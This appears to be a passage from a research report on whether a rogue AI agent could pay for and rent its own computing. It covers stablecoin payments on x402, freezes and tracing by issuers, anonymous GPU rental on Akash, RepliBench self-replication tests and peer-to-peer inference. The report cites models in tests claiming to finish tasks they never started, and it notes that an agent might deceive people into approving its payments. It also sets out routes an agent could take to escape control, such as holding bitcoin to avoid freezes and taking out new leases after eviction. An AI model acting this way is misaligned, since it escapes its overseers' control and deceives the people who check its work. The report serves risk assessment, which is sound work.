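Ling and colleagues studied 280 days of settlements on Base, up to June 23, 2026. By number, 21% were fictitious and 64% were internal. The other 15% went to recipients outside any group the researchers could identify. By value, 54% of the $44.1 million was fictitious, so at most $20.3 million could have been real purchases from independent sellers. The researchers could trace only $188,000 to a service they could name, and the true amount lies between those two figures.

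Hodge used cruder filters and arrived at a similar upper figure. After removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, Hodge was left with $25.6 million. Hodge then used two tests to estimate how much of this came from agents rather than simple scripts. The looser test counted payers whose amounts were small and varied. The stricter one also required activity over several months and either a listing in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, between 0.6% and 7.5% of the money came from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. Hodge acknowledges that the tests would miss an agent that buys one thing from one seller at a fixed price. Many useful agents may do that. Forkast reports a comparable finding by Artemis Analytics that about half of x402 transactions were artificial.

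The sums remained small after the period that Ling and colleagues studied. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million x402 payments from 16,892 buyers on Base in the 30 days to early August. The payments totaled $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents per payment and $38 per buyer. These figures were not filtered for fake activity.

There isn't much to buy either. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers on Base in the main x402 catalog, but these listed only 811 different payment recipients, and only 249 of those had ever earned at least $10. Two automated listing services had produced more than three-quarters of the offers. When the team contacted the 910 servers behind the catalog, about half still responded with a request for payment.

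These figures are a poor guide to what a rogue agent could spend, because they leave out ordinary stablecoin transfers. If an agent paid a month's server rent by sending USDC straight to the host's address, none of the figures would include the payment.

### The case that cryptocurrency makes agents more dangerous

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency opens up ways for AI to cause harm that bank accounts do not, and they trace the danger to four properties. Sovereignty means that no bank or government can halt a transfer on a blockchain without controlling most of its computers. Immutability means that nobody can reverse a recorded transfer or, in most cases, delete a smart contract. Pseudonymity means that the ledger shows addresses but no names. Finally, transactions are "trustless" because a smart contract can pay automatically when a condition is met, so strangers can do business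 without trusting each other.

Marino and Juels's running example is an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and decides to launch a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can remove the contract, so it may keep taking victims' money after the agent has stopped, a harm they call "autonomy". Investigators may be unable to tell which agent wrote the contract, or whether a human did, which they call "anonymity". The agent could then use its profits to fund a second contract that automatically rewards people for committing crimes, an example of "automaticity".

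A seller of computing could publish a smart contract that automatically serves anyone who pays. An AI agent that pays for its own computing could then buy it without the seller knowing that the customer was a machine.

The argument is strongest for coins without an issuer, such as bitcoin and ether. Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts can never be frozen, but elsewhere acknowledge that the companies behind the main stablecoins can freeze funds. This exception is large, since USDC is one of those stablecoins and Hodge found that it carried 99.6% of the value moved on x402. Marino and Juels also acknowledge that investigators can sometimes identify pseudonymous users because the ledger is public, that some smart contracts include "escape hatches", and that Ethereum has rolled back its ledger at least once.

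They propose four kinds of remedy. Developers should test agents for their ability to use and misuse blockchains, and add guardrails such as spending limits, multiple required signatures and kill switches for smart contracts. Exchanges and wallet companies should watch for patterns typical of agents. Stablecoin issuers could demand proof of human approval, perhaps a fingerprint or face scan on a phone, before allowing an unusual payment.

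Tests and guardrails depend on a cooperative developer, and a person who deliberately releases an agent built on an open-weight model can omit them. Monitoring and human approval would still apply to such an agent, because exchanges and issuers carry them out. But many legitimate businesses also make automated payments at odd hours, and an issuer that held every such payment until a person approved it with a fingerprint would lose customers. Marino and Juels add that an agent might deceive a person into approving its payments.

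### Whether an agent needs cryptocurrency at all

Juels also co-edited the IC3 survey, in which Allen and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the benefits. They write that the cryptocurrency industry has shown that agents can pay with its systems, but has not yet shown quantitatively that this works better than the centralized alternatives. They do see promise in low fees, fast settlement, and a payment system that doesn't assume a human owner.

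Small online payments repeatedly failed to catch on, even after cryptocurrency had lowered the fees, because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. Agents can make thousands of these decisions without tiring. But this removes the obstacle for every payment system, including one that a bank or card company might build, which is a reason to doubt that agents will favor cryptocurrency.

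Fees favor cryptocurrency for very small purchases. Jin and colleagues cite Stripe's standard US card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which would be fifteen times the price of a two-cent request to a model. Sellers can avoid this by selling prepaid credit, so that one $20 card payment covers a thousand requests. The difference matters little for larger bills. The card fee on a $50 server bill is $1.75, or 3.5%, and the seller pays it.

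An honest company therefore gains only modestly from having its agents pay in cryptocurrency. A rogue agent has a different reason to use it, because it has no responsible person to open a bank account for it. The survey's doubts about the business case are compatible with Marino and Juels's worry. But they suggest that sellers may be slow to accept cryptocurrency, since their ordinary customers don't need it. A rogue agent can buy only from sellers who accept it.

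### Issuers that can freeze the money

A stablecoin is a smart contract, and the contracts for the leading ones include a list of blocked addresses that the issuer controls. Once the issuer adds an address, the contract rejects transfers from it. Self-custody doesn't protect an agent from this, because the contract rejects the transfer even if the agent holds the private key and produces a valid signature.

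A freeze can come too late, because somebody must first notice the agent, work out which addresses it uses and convince the issuer or a court to act, while the agent can transfer its money in seconds. A freeze is most likely to catch money that stays at one address, such as a reserve the agent keeps for bad months. It also affects only the blocked address, so an agent with funds elsewhere can continue operating with less money.

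US and EU law both put duties on stablecoin issuers. The US GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by January 18, 2027, allows only approved companies to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. It places them under anti-money-laundering law and requires them to have the technical ability to freeze or seize tokens under a lawful order. In the EU, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) allows only authorized banks and electronic-money institutions to issue single-currency stablecoins, and they must redeem the tokens at face value. Neither law requires people to identify themselves just to hold a stablecoin in a self-custodial wallet, so an agent can hold one.

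An agent could avoid issuers by keeping its savings in bitcoin. Wu reports an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave 36 leading models 9,000 scenarios with open-ended decisions about money. The models chose stablecoins for payments in 53% of cases and bitcoin for long-term savings in 79%. Nobody can freeze bitcoin in a self-custodial wallet, but its price can fall sharply. An agent with $6,000 that loses $20 a day would last 300 days, or 210 if its savings first dropped by 30%.

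### Exchanges, tracing and sanctions

Most financial regulation of cryptocurrency applies where people exchange it for ordinary money. Allen and colleagues trace this approach in the US to 2013, when FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, issued guidance separating "users" of virtual currency from "exchangers" and "administrators". Only exchangers and administrators count as money transmitters, which must identify their customers. An agent that spends its own coins looks most like a user. Allen and colleagues note that if no human directs the agent's payments, it is unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible.

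The EU also regulates transfers between exchanges and self-custodial wallets. Under its rules on transfers of funds, an exchange must collect information on the sender and recipient of a cryptocurrency transfer. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from their own self-custodial wallet, the exchange must verify that the customer controls the wallet. A human who funds an agent from a European exchange account is therefore likely to leave a record of the transfer.

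People can do a lot with cryptocurrency without going through a company that reports their transactions. The Block's *Chainalysis says global crypto taxable activity topped $457 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that only 14% of global taxable cryptocurrency activity in 2025 consisted of events covered by CARF, an international framework under which cryptocurrency companies report customers' transactions to tax authorities. The rest included trading on decentralized exchanges, transfers between individuals, and payments. These figures measure taxable activity, not identity checks, and many of the coins will have passed through such a check earlier. Transparency International U.S. (2026) notes that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, highlighted the misuse of stablecoins through self-custodial wallets and direct transfers in a 2026 report.

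Such transfers still leave a public trail showing how much each address sent, when and to whom. Ling and colleagues used this trail to group wallets by their common source of funds. The same method could expose a lineage of agents that share one treasury, since an investigator who finds one copy can follow its payments to the others. Privacy tools can make trails harder to follow, and since 2019 FinCEN has classified anonymizing services as money transmitters.

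A trail of cryptocurrency payments leads to addresses, which don't reveal which computer the agent runs on. To stop the agent, an investigator has to follow the payments to a seller that can identify the computer, such as the company that rents the agent a server. Someone also has to notice the agent first, and Hodge observes that agents' payments are usually too small to trigger alarms based on value and too numerous for controls designed around human habits. A monthly server payment would be even less conspicuous, because thousands of people make similar ones.

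A government can also put an address on a sanctions list. Companies under its authority must then refuse money from that address, and the listing can prompt Circle and Tether to freeze the address's tokens. The network will still process transfers from the address, so sanctions rely on the same companies as the other controls. They also require someone to identify the address first, as those controls do.

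### Spending without ever converting

An agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it directly never has to pass an exchange's identity check, and no bank or card company can close its account. If it also avoids stablecoins, no issuer can freeze its money. A public ledger still records its transactions, and any seller can still refuse to serve it.

Nearly every seller in the x402 catalog asks for USDC, according to Hodge, so an agent that avoided stablecoins by keeping its savings in bitcoin or ether would have to swap some for USDC before buying there. Circle could freeze that USDC at any time before the agent spent it.

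The larger restriction is that most of the economy uses ordinary money. Visa's *Crypto card activity rebounds, expands globally* explains that when a customer pays with a card linked to cryptocurrency, the card system converts their digital assets into local currency at the moment of purchase, and the shop receives a normal payment. But the card's issuer will generally want to know who the cardholder is, so the identity check moves from the exchange to the card company.

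Without a card, a bank account or a human helper, the agent can't buy from anyone who takes only ordinary money. That rules out most shops and landlords, and the large cloud companies, which generally bill a card or a bank account. It can still buy data and model output from sellers on x402, as long as they stay in business and will serve it. It can also rent machines from hosts that accept cryptocurrency, and the machines available determine how large a model it can run itself.

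## Renting computers anonymously and through decentralized marketplaces

A wallet is useful to an agent only if somebody will rent it a machine. Sellers of computing that accept cryptocurrency often advertise themselves as permissionless, a word that can stand for four properties:

- **Payment without a bank:** the seller accepts cryptocurrency.
- **Sign-up without identity:** the seller doesn't verify who the customer is.
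- **A host that can't see the workload:** the machine's owner can't read what the customer runs on it.
- **A host that can't evict the customer:** nobody can end the rental as long as the customer pays.

A service can have one of these without the others. A company that takes bitcoin may still ask for a passport. Another may ask for just an email address but accept only bank cards, whose issuers have already identified the customer.

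The owner of a machine can normally read everything in its memory. If an agent is running on it, that includes the private keys to the agent's wallet, so the owner could steal the agent's money or notice what it was doing. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to keep the owner from reading what is inside, though the owner can still switch the machine off.

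### Four kinds of seller

| Kind of seller | Payment without a bank | Sign-up without identity | Host can't see the workload | Host can't evict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clouds | Rarely | No | Possible on special processors | No |
| Small GPU clouds | Some companies | Depends on the company and the order | Usually not | No |
| Marketplaces of independent owners | Usually | The blockchain asks for none, but a website or owner may | Usually not | No, each owner controls their own machine |
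| Resellers of model access paid in cryptocurrency | Yes | Often | Usually not, because the reseller handles every prompt | No |

Large cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) identify customers mainly through their payment details and phone numbers. A customer can run thousands of machines from one account, and the provider can stop them all by closing it. If someone released an agent with a working account, the agent could use the account until the provider or the account holder noticed.

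Small GPU clouds rent out graphics processors from a few data centers. Unless the law requires identity checks, each company decides what to ask customers. A company that rents out whole eight-GPU servers has a commercial reason to find out who wants one, because the equipment is expensive.

Some resellers sell a model's output for cryptocurrency, one request at a time. An agent that buys from them doesn't need a GPU, only a cheap server for its harness and stored notes. This is the easiest way for an agent to use a large model, but the agent again depends on a supplier that can read and refuse each request. If the reseller buys its output from a company like OpenAI, that company can close the reseller's account and cut off all its customers at once. If the reseller runs an open-weight model, it needs a GPU host, which may well know who the reseller is.

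No kind of seller in the table offers protection from eviction. Marketplaces come closest, because no single company owns all the machines.

### One rental on Akash

Akash Network is a decentralized GPU marketplace with its own blockchain and token, AKT. Suppose an agent wants a 24 GB graphics card to run the 27-billion-parameter model described earlier. It writes a short file that specifies the card, the storage, the software to start and the highest price it will pay. It then signs a transaction that publishes the hardware requirements on the blockchain as an order and locks up a deposit, say $50.

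Owners run a program that watches for new orders and bids on those their machines can fill. The agent accepts one of the bids, and the blockchain records a lease between the agent's address and the owner's. The deposit stays in escrow, where neither side holds it, and the blockchain releases it to the owner gradually. At 50 cents an hour, a $50 deposit lasts 100 hours.

The agent now sends the rest of its file directly to the owner's machine, which downloads the software and starts it in a container, a walled-off part of the system with its own files. The lease ends when the agent or the owner closes it, or when the deposit runs out. The container's files normally disappear when the lease ends, so an agent that let its deposit run out would lose any notes it hadn't copied elsewhere.

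The computer's owner can probably see what the agent is doing. Simplify's *Akash Network*, a company profile on a job site, describes an Akash demonstration of sealed hardware that lacks attestation. Attestation lets a remote customer verify what software is running in a processor's sealed area. Without it, the customer has to trust the owner's claim that the area is sealed at all.

Akash Network recently changed how its customers pay. In figures published with its review of 2025, Akash reports that customers spent 1.94 million AKT and $806,726 in USDC. Since March 2026, according to the website Crypto AI Tracker, the marketplace has used a dollar-pegged token called ACT, which the system creates by destroying AKT. An agent with only bitcoin would therefore have to convert some of it before renting anything there.

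### Who can refuse or end the rental

The owner of the machine has the most direct control. Owners do not have to bid on an order, and they can close a lease they regret or shut off the machine, though they then lose the remaining income. Many owners keep their machines in a data center, whose operator can disconnect the machines after a complaint.

Some owners rely on a home internet provider rather than a data center. In early 2026 Akash Network opened sign-ups for Homenode, a program that lets individuals rent out consumer graphics cards such as the RTX 4090 and 5090 for inference. These owners have to register on Akash's website, so its operator has some record of who they are.

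Many customers place their orders through a website, whose operator can block visitors or require them to log in. The operator doesn't control the market, however, because orders are blockchain transactions that other software can also submit.

Token holders can change the rules for everybody by vote. For example, the switch to ACT went live on March 23, 2026, after they passed Proposal 318. They could in principle vote to exclude an address, but a vote takes time and an agent can create a new address instantly. A rule for all owners, such as requiring them to check customers' identities, would be harder for an agent to escape but would drive away some honest customers.

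The core developers also have considerable influence. Akash Network's *Q4 2025 Report* describes new "permissioned" smart contracts that let them update parts of the network without weeks of coordination. The developers also set up a price oracle, a service that supplies the blockchain with the current dollar price of AKT. The system needs that price to create ACT, so customers might be unable to buy more ACT if the oracle failed or somebody turned it off.

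Any one of these parties can end or obstruct a rental, but an evicted agent can place a new order within minutes. Eviction by individual owners therefore raises the takedown rate but does little to slow the launch of new copies. Owners could slow new launches by telling each other what a suspicious workload looks like. This is plausible on Akash because the whole market has only about 60 providers.

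### How many machines there are

An undated snapshot of Akash Network's dashboard listed 73 active providers with 645 GPUs, 427 of them in use. For 2025, Akash reported more than 1,000 GPUs "deployed" and an average utilization of 60%. But Crypto AI Tracker, citing Akash's own disclosures, lists a capacity of 587 GPUs in the last quarter of 2025, down 16% from the quarter before. The two totals are hard to reconcile, though perhaps "deployed" counts every GPU connected at some point during the year.

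Around May 2026, the trade publication AMBCrypto reported that Akash had 61 active providers and 217 available GPUs. On Akash's own dashboard, "available" meant unrented, so the total number of GPUs was probably larger.

Utilization of 60% doesn't mean that the other 40% of GPUs are ready to rent. In *Akash Network*, a review for the research company SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe trying to rent an H200, one of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, on the Akash marketplace. They couldn't get an H200 or the older H100. They then tried AMD's MI100 and two consumer cards, the RTX 3080 and 4090, and were still waiting for bids after a few hours. They rated the marketplace "Underperforming", although they thought it could improve quickly if it fixed critical problems such as the lack of modern GPUs and security attestation. This was a single test, so it can't establish how often orders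 fail.

The mix of cards determines which models an agent could run:

- **27 billion parameters at 4 bits (13.5 GB):** One RTX 4090 with 24 GB is enough, and so is one RTX 5090 with 32 GB. An RTX 3080, with 10 or 12 GB, is too small.
- **One trillion parameters at 4 bits (500 GB):** The agent needs a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, or four H200s with 141 GB each. It would take 21 RTX 4090s to hold the weights, which is more than a single machine normally has, so the agent would have to split the model across several hosts.

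Akash offers little to an agent trying to run its own large model. Even if all 217 available GPUs had 80 GB of memory and came in servers of eight, they would make up only 27 servers. Many of the cards were consumer models, so the real number was lower, and Nanos and colleagues found no such servers they could rent.

Other networks advertise far more hardware. Wu reports that io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000, or roughly 1% to 2%, are active on a typical day. The total includes old registrations and the large number of fake devices added in 2024. Wu adds that no independent body checks claimed capacity against actual capacity on such networks, so the figures for Akash also come mainly from Akash.

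Centralized hosting is far larger. Wu estimates that eleven publicly traded bitcoin-mining companies have committed about 2,700 megawatts of power to AI, much of it under contracts with companies such as Microsoft, AWS and CoreWeave. That is enough for 1.8 million GPUs, assuming each takes 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. This is thousands of times the capacity Akash reports, and these miners are only one group of suppliers to the large clouds.

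The small size of the marketplaces limits how far a population of agents could spread on them. At the earlier example's growth rate of 5% a day, one copy would become 217 in about three and a half months. By then the agents would have rented every GPU that was free on Akash in May 2026. Long before that, prices would have risen and the owners would have noticed many new customers running the same model.

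### What the machines cost

Wu's figures allow a rough estimate of Akash's prices. The network earned about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025, or about $460 an hour. If customers were using 400 to 600 GPUs, each GPU earned roughly $0.80 to $1.15 an hour. This estimate somewhat overstates the price of renting a GPU, because the revenue includes rent for ordinary processors and storage. It also averages cheap consumer cards with expensive data-center ones.

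At $1 an hour, one GPU costs $24 a day and eight cost $192. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs would normally cost more, because data-center GPUs rent for more than consumer cards.

Marketplaces advertise large discounts. Allen and colleagues cite claims that computing costs 50–70% less on Theta Network and 70–85% less on Akash than on AWS. Akash compares its prices with those of SageMaker, a managed AWS service that generally costs more than AWS's plain servers. Small GPU clouds would be a fairer comparison, since they also charge less than AWS.

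Allen and colleagues say the price per GPU-hour can be misleading and recommend counting how many tokens a customer gets per dollar. Suppose one card costs $1 an hour and generates 40 tokens a second, while another costs $2 an hour and generates 120. A million tokens would cost $6.94 on the first and $4.63 on the second.

Allen and colleagues are nevertheless fairly favorable to using these marketplaces for inference. Connections between machines that belong to different owners are slow, which is a serious handicap for training a large model on thousands of GPUs, but inference needs far fewer. They note that 16 H100s are enough to serve DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. They consider inference that can wait, such as summarizing meetings or reviewing documents, a particularly promising use. An agent working alone often has no user waiting for a reply, so much of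 its inference can wait.

The survey raises doubts about the networks' reliability. Owners might lie about their processors or connections, or divide one good machine into many small rentals to collect more rewards. Some networks base prices only on a machine's capacity, so customers can't tell from the price whether it will stay online. Allen and colleagues call for third-party measurements of these networks, which would also help show how easily an agent could keep running on them.

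Subsidies keep some prices low. Bittensor is a network that pays suppliers of AI services in its own token, TAO. Its leading sub-network, Chutes, pays out 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earns from customers, according to Wu. In December 2025 Bittensor halved the number of new tokens it issues each day, from 7,200 to 3,600. If customers' payments don't grow enough to replace the subsidy, prices will rise or suppliers will leave. An agent that could barely afford inference at the subsidized price would then struggle to keep buying it.

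### Testing whether a model can rent a server

Even where machines are available, the agent has to be able to order and pay for them. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested this skill with *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations of the abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. The evaluations cover four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running out of human control. An agent built on an open-weight model can skip the first.

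The evaluations used simulated versions of outside services where possible. In one, the model had to open an AWS account and complete the email and text-message verification. In another, it had to set up a Bitcoin wallet and send a payment from it. In a third, it had to get past a simple identity check using a fabricated identity document and a matching selfie.

The institute tested seven leading models, which did very well at choosing and setting up servers on providers' websites and at handling cryptocurrency transactions. But they failed the identity check completely, often submitting crude drawings of identity cards, and struggled to install lasting copies of an agent from scratch.

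Press coverage has blurred the difference between paying and proving one's identity. *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Сизов, 2026) relays in Ukrainian a December 2026 TechCrunch report that describes payment for computing as one of the hardest obstacles in the institute's tests. The report explains that renting a server takes a bank account or another means of payment, which requires an identity check to get. The institute's results support this for bank accounts. However, models that could send bitcoin had little trouble paying, but they couldn't pass as a person. The test therefore shows a barrier at sellers that check identity and a much smaller one at sellers that take cryptocurrency from anybody.

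The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts would score 52%. A 7% success rate may be good enough for ordering a server, where a failed attempt does little harm. It would be much less useful in an identity check, where a rejected document can lead the provider to block the customer.

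The test could also understate what models can do. Some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, while others ended their runs early or reported finishing tasks they had never started. The institute also expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators came out after its tests. However, real providers can use stricter checks than the simple one in RepliBench.

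### Later measurements

The rise in measured capability from 5% to 60% mentioned earlier comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and covers only 11 of the 20 evaluations. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were still better at obtaining computing and money than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The institute judged the models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence without being noticed.

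The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concluded in February, using the institute's results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, that systems of the time could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in real environments. The attack on Hugging Face that July weakens this conclusion, since OpenAI's agents kept up a complicated operation for days. But they didn't have to rent anything, so the attack is little evidence of how well they could have rented computers.

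Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded 19 studies on whether each measured the ability it claimed to measure, covered that ability fully, and used realistic enough conditions. They had two studies on autonomous replication, whose results conflicted, and rated the evidence "Speculative". The rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it can't rule out that newer ones have the ability.

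Uuk and colleagues point out that better evidence may be unattainable for the most dangerous abilities. The most realistic test of a self-copying agent would be to release one on the internet, which no responsible researcher would do. Renting is easier to study safely. Researchers could give an agent a small budget and a harmless program to host, get the sellers' consent, and record how often it obtained a machine and how long it kept each one. Such a test would provide better evidence on whether an agent can buy computing than another simulation score would.

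### Whether the infrastructure already exists

The cryptocurrency investor Haseeb Qureshi claimed in 2026 that the infrastructure such agents need already exists. He is largely right about agents with modest needs. Software can create a wallet, place an order on a marketplace and start an open-weight model without a bank or an identity check, if a computer's owner accepts the order. An agent with $6,000 could rent a GPU at $1 an hour for 250 days. It is unclear whether a model small enough to run on that GPU could cope with evictions, missed payments and dishonest hosts for that long.

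The claim is much weaker for an agent that needs to run a very large model. The same $6,000 would pay for eight GPUs for at most a month, and an anonymous customer might not find eight suitable GPUs in one machine. The agent could use a reseller instead, but it would depend on a company that can read and refuse its requests.

Finding and paying for computing still holds rogue agents back, according to TechCrunch's reporting as relayed by Сизов. Researchers quoted there expect costs and identity checks only to delay such agents. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, thinks unauthorized copying is more plausible inside AI companies, where large computers and the credentials to use them are already available. The report also describes an AI hacker that spent two weeks trying to steal access to leading models from the company Perplexity. An agent that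 steals computing instead of renting it doesn't need a wallet or a willing seller.

An agent that rents GPUs has to compete with everyone else who wants them. Wu mentions shortages that leave many researchers and institutions in developing countries without access, even though they can identify themselves and have bank accounts. When GPUs are scarce, a seller can choose its customers, and will usually prefer a company that signs a one-year contract to an anonymous customer with a deposit for 100 hours.

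## Running a model across many strangers' computers

An agent that can't rent eight suitable GPUs in one machine might still find eight single GPUs that belong to different people. Peer-to-peer inference splits one model across different people's computers, each of which holds part of the weights. If it worked well, an agent could use a large model that no single computer owner could take away.

### How the machines share the work

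A large language model is a stack of layers, and the output of each layer is the input of the next. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each of eight machines holds ten of them. They produce a token as follows:

1. The client, a program on the user's own computer, converts the latest token into a list of numbers and sends it to the machine with layers 1 to 10.
2. That machine runs its ten layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the machine with layers 11 to 20.
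3. The other seven machines run their layers in turn, each passing its activations on.
4. The last machine's output yields the next token, which goes back to the start for another round.

Engineers call this arrangement a pipeline and each machine a stage. They could instead divide every layer among all the machines, but the machines would then have to exchange results within each layer, which is practical only inside a server or data center.

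Each machine keeps the working memory for its own layers, so the machines only need to send each other the newest token's activations. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) puts their size at 24 kilobytes per token for a model with 175 billion parameters.

Some peer-to-peer networks use a simpler method, routing each request to one machine that holds the whole model. In *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network*, Nair and Saini (2026) simulated a scheme that picks the machine that has already processed the longest matching beginning of the request's text, so that part doesn't have to be processed again. Routing gives an agent a choice of hosts, but only for models that fit on one machine.

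### Estimating the speed

For a single text, the time per token is a sum over the stages:

**time per token = Σ (computing time + network delay)**

If a model runs in eight stages, each taking 10 milliseconds (ms) to compute and 50 ms to pass on its result, each token takes 8 × (10 + 50) = 480 ms, so the model generates about two tokens a second. Infinitely fast processors would raise this only to 2.5 tokens a second, because the network delay alone totals 400 ms.

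More bandwidth doesn't help much either. At 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), 24 kilobytes take about 2 ms to send, and the rest of the 50 ms is travel time. Borzunov and colleagues measured this with a 70-billion-parameter model on three machines. Cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 Mbit/s left the speed at 2.29 tokens a second, but raising the round-trip delay from under 5 ms to 100 ms reduced it to 1.57.

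Bandwidth matters more when the model reads a long text, because the activations for every token have to cross every connection. For 32,000 tokens at 24 kilobytes each, nearly 800 megabytes must cross each connection, which takes about a minute at 100 Mbit/s. The machines can overlap this work by passing the text along in chunks, but the delay would still be noticeable for an agent that reads long command outputs.

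Batching, or processing several texts together, makes better use of the machines. In the eight-stage example, each machine computes for 10 ms and then waits 470 ms, which it could spend on other texts. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three consumer GPUs with connections slowed to 20 Mbit/s. They got a total of 67 tokens a second across 32 texts, so each text grew by only about two tokens a second. Batching helps a network with many users or an agent that can divide its work into parallel jobs, but it doesn't help an agent that needs one result before it can take the next step.

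Memory limits batching because each text needs its own working memory. *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), a technical post from Prime Intellect, which builds decentralized AI systems, calculates that an older 13-billion-parameter model needs 3.35 GB for each text of 4,096 tokens. Twice as many machines can hold twice as many texts, but each token then passes through twice as many stages, so total output doesn't rise.

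Speculative decoding speeds up the generation of a single text. A small, fast draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass through the pipeline. If drafting takes 40 ms and each pass yields three tokens on average, the eight-stage pipeline produces almost six tokens a second instead of two.

The guesses add to the data that the machines have to send. According to Chen and colleagues, speculation pays only if the connection is faster than

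**B × (N − a) × D ÷ [(a − 1) × t_net + (a − m) × t_comp − c ÷ n]**

B is the number of texts in the batch, N the number of guessed tokens per text, a the average number of tokens each pass yields, and D the data per token. There are n stages, each with a fixed network delay t_net and a computing time t_comp. Checking the guesses takes m times as long as computing one token, and drafting them takes c. In the example, with eight guesses and m = 1, one text needs a connection of about 9 Mbit/s, which most homes have, and a batch of 32 texts needs about 270 Mbit/s. In Chen and colleagues' batched tests, speculation was the best choice only on a 45,000 Mbit/s data-center network.

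### Petals and its successors

*Petals* (2022) introduced Petals, the first system to show that volunteers could run a very large model this way. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 servers in private homes and university labs across Europe and North America. It produced 0.83 tokens a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens took about 20 minutes. Someone with one GPU could instead keep the weights in ordinary memory and load them onto the GPU layer by layer, but Borzunov and colleagues calculated that this would produce at most 0.18 tokens a second. *SwarmHarness* (2026), a paper on a later network, reports secondhand that Petals had over 800 active machines at its peak, although it didn't pay contributors.

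Later systems mostly try to reduce the number of stages or the delay from each connection. Parallax (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the arrangement with the fewest stages and then picks the fastest available chain for each request. If four larger machines replaced the eight in the example and took 20 ms each to compute, a token would take 4 × (20 + 50) = 280 ms instead of 480. In one test with a 32-billion-parameter model, Parallax completed 0.40 requests a second, against 0.11 for an earlier system. Tong and colleagues had provisioned all seven test machines, which they call volunteer nodes, in data centers about 10 ms apart, so the result is weak evidence about strangers' home computers.

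Chen and colleagues built BloomBee on top of Petals. It compresses activations and lets each machine send one part of a batch while computing the next. It can also move working memory out of the GPU, so the 30-billion-parameter model fits on two GPUs instead of three. On the slowest connection, dropping a machine from the pipeline raised speed by 22%.

| System | Model | Machines | Tokens per second |
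|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3 GPUs, simulated 100 ms round trip | 1.57 |
| Petals | BLOOM, 176 billion | 14 servers on two continents | 0.83 |
| BloomBee | LLaMA, 30 billion | 3 GPUs, simulated 20 Mbit/s | 67 for 32 texts, about 2 each |
| Mesh LLM | GLM 5.2 | 2 Macs, simulated 5 ms delay | About 10 |

The largest demonstration was a data-generation project in mid-2025. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes splitting DeepSeek-R1-0528 across contributors' machines to write four million worked solutions to reasoning problems. Over 1,250 GPUs joined in three days, ranging from gaming cards to data-center processors. One contributor can bring hundreds of GPUs, so the GPU count doesn't show how many people took part. The project suited a slow network unusually well because nobody was waiting for any particular answer.

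### What is running in late 2026

Mesh LLM, an open-source project, runs a free public network that people can use even without contributing a GPU. Its catalog has more than 40 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters (McKelvey, 2026, *Mesh LLM*). But according to its documentation, the software splits a model only if it doesn't fit on one machine, and never across machines with a delay above 80 ms. The project has therefore largely given up on running one model across computers around the world.

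The speed in the table comes from a test on two Macs, which the user i386 described in a Hacker News discussion started by tionis (2026). i386 said that splitting a model works quite well between machines in the same metropolitan area but is "not super fast" over global connections. In Conffab's *What If You Never Needed an API Key Again*, a recorded 2026 talk, one of the developers reports running a model with about 480 billion parameters on ordinary office networking, with a large drop in speed between Australian states. He calls the public network demo-ware, with no guarantees and no rewards for contributors. Its console sometimes shows thousands of machines. He attributes this to attackers or to somebody playing around with a large fleet, so the count is not a reliable measure of how many independent owners take part.

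BeeNet pays contributors in credits and sends each job to a single GPU. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, sent BeeNet 32 requests on October 18, 2026, and all succeeded. Every response carried the same label for a cluster of RTX 4090 cards, so the test provides no evidence that independent owners did the work.

The Petals software is still available, but a public Petals network works only while volunteers host every layer of the model. Prime Intellect hasn't relied on strangers to serve its own model to customers. In November 2025 it named two companies, Parasail and Nebius, as inference providers for INTELLECT-3, according to Sacra's business profile *Prime Intellect*. So the public networks of late 2026 mainly route an agent's requests to models that fit on one machine.

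### Machines that leave

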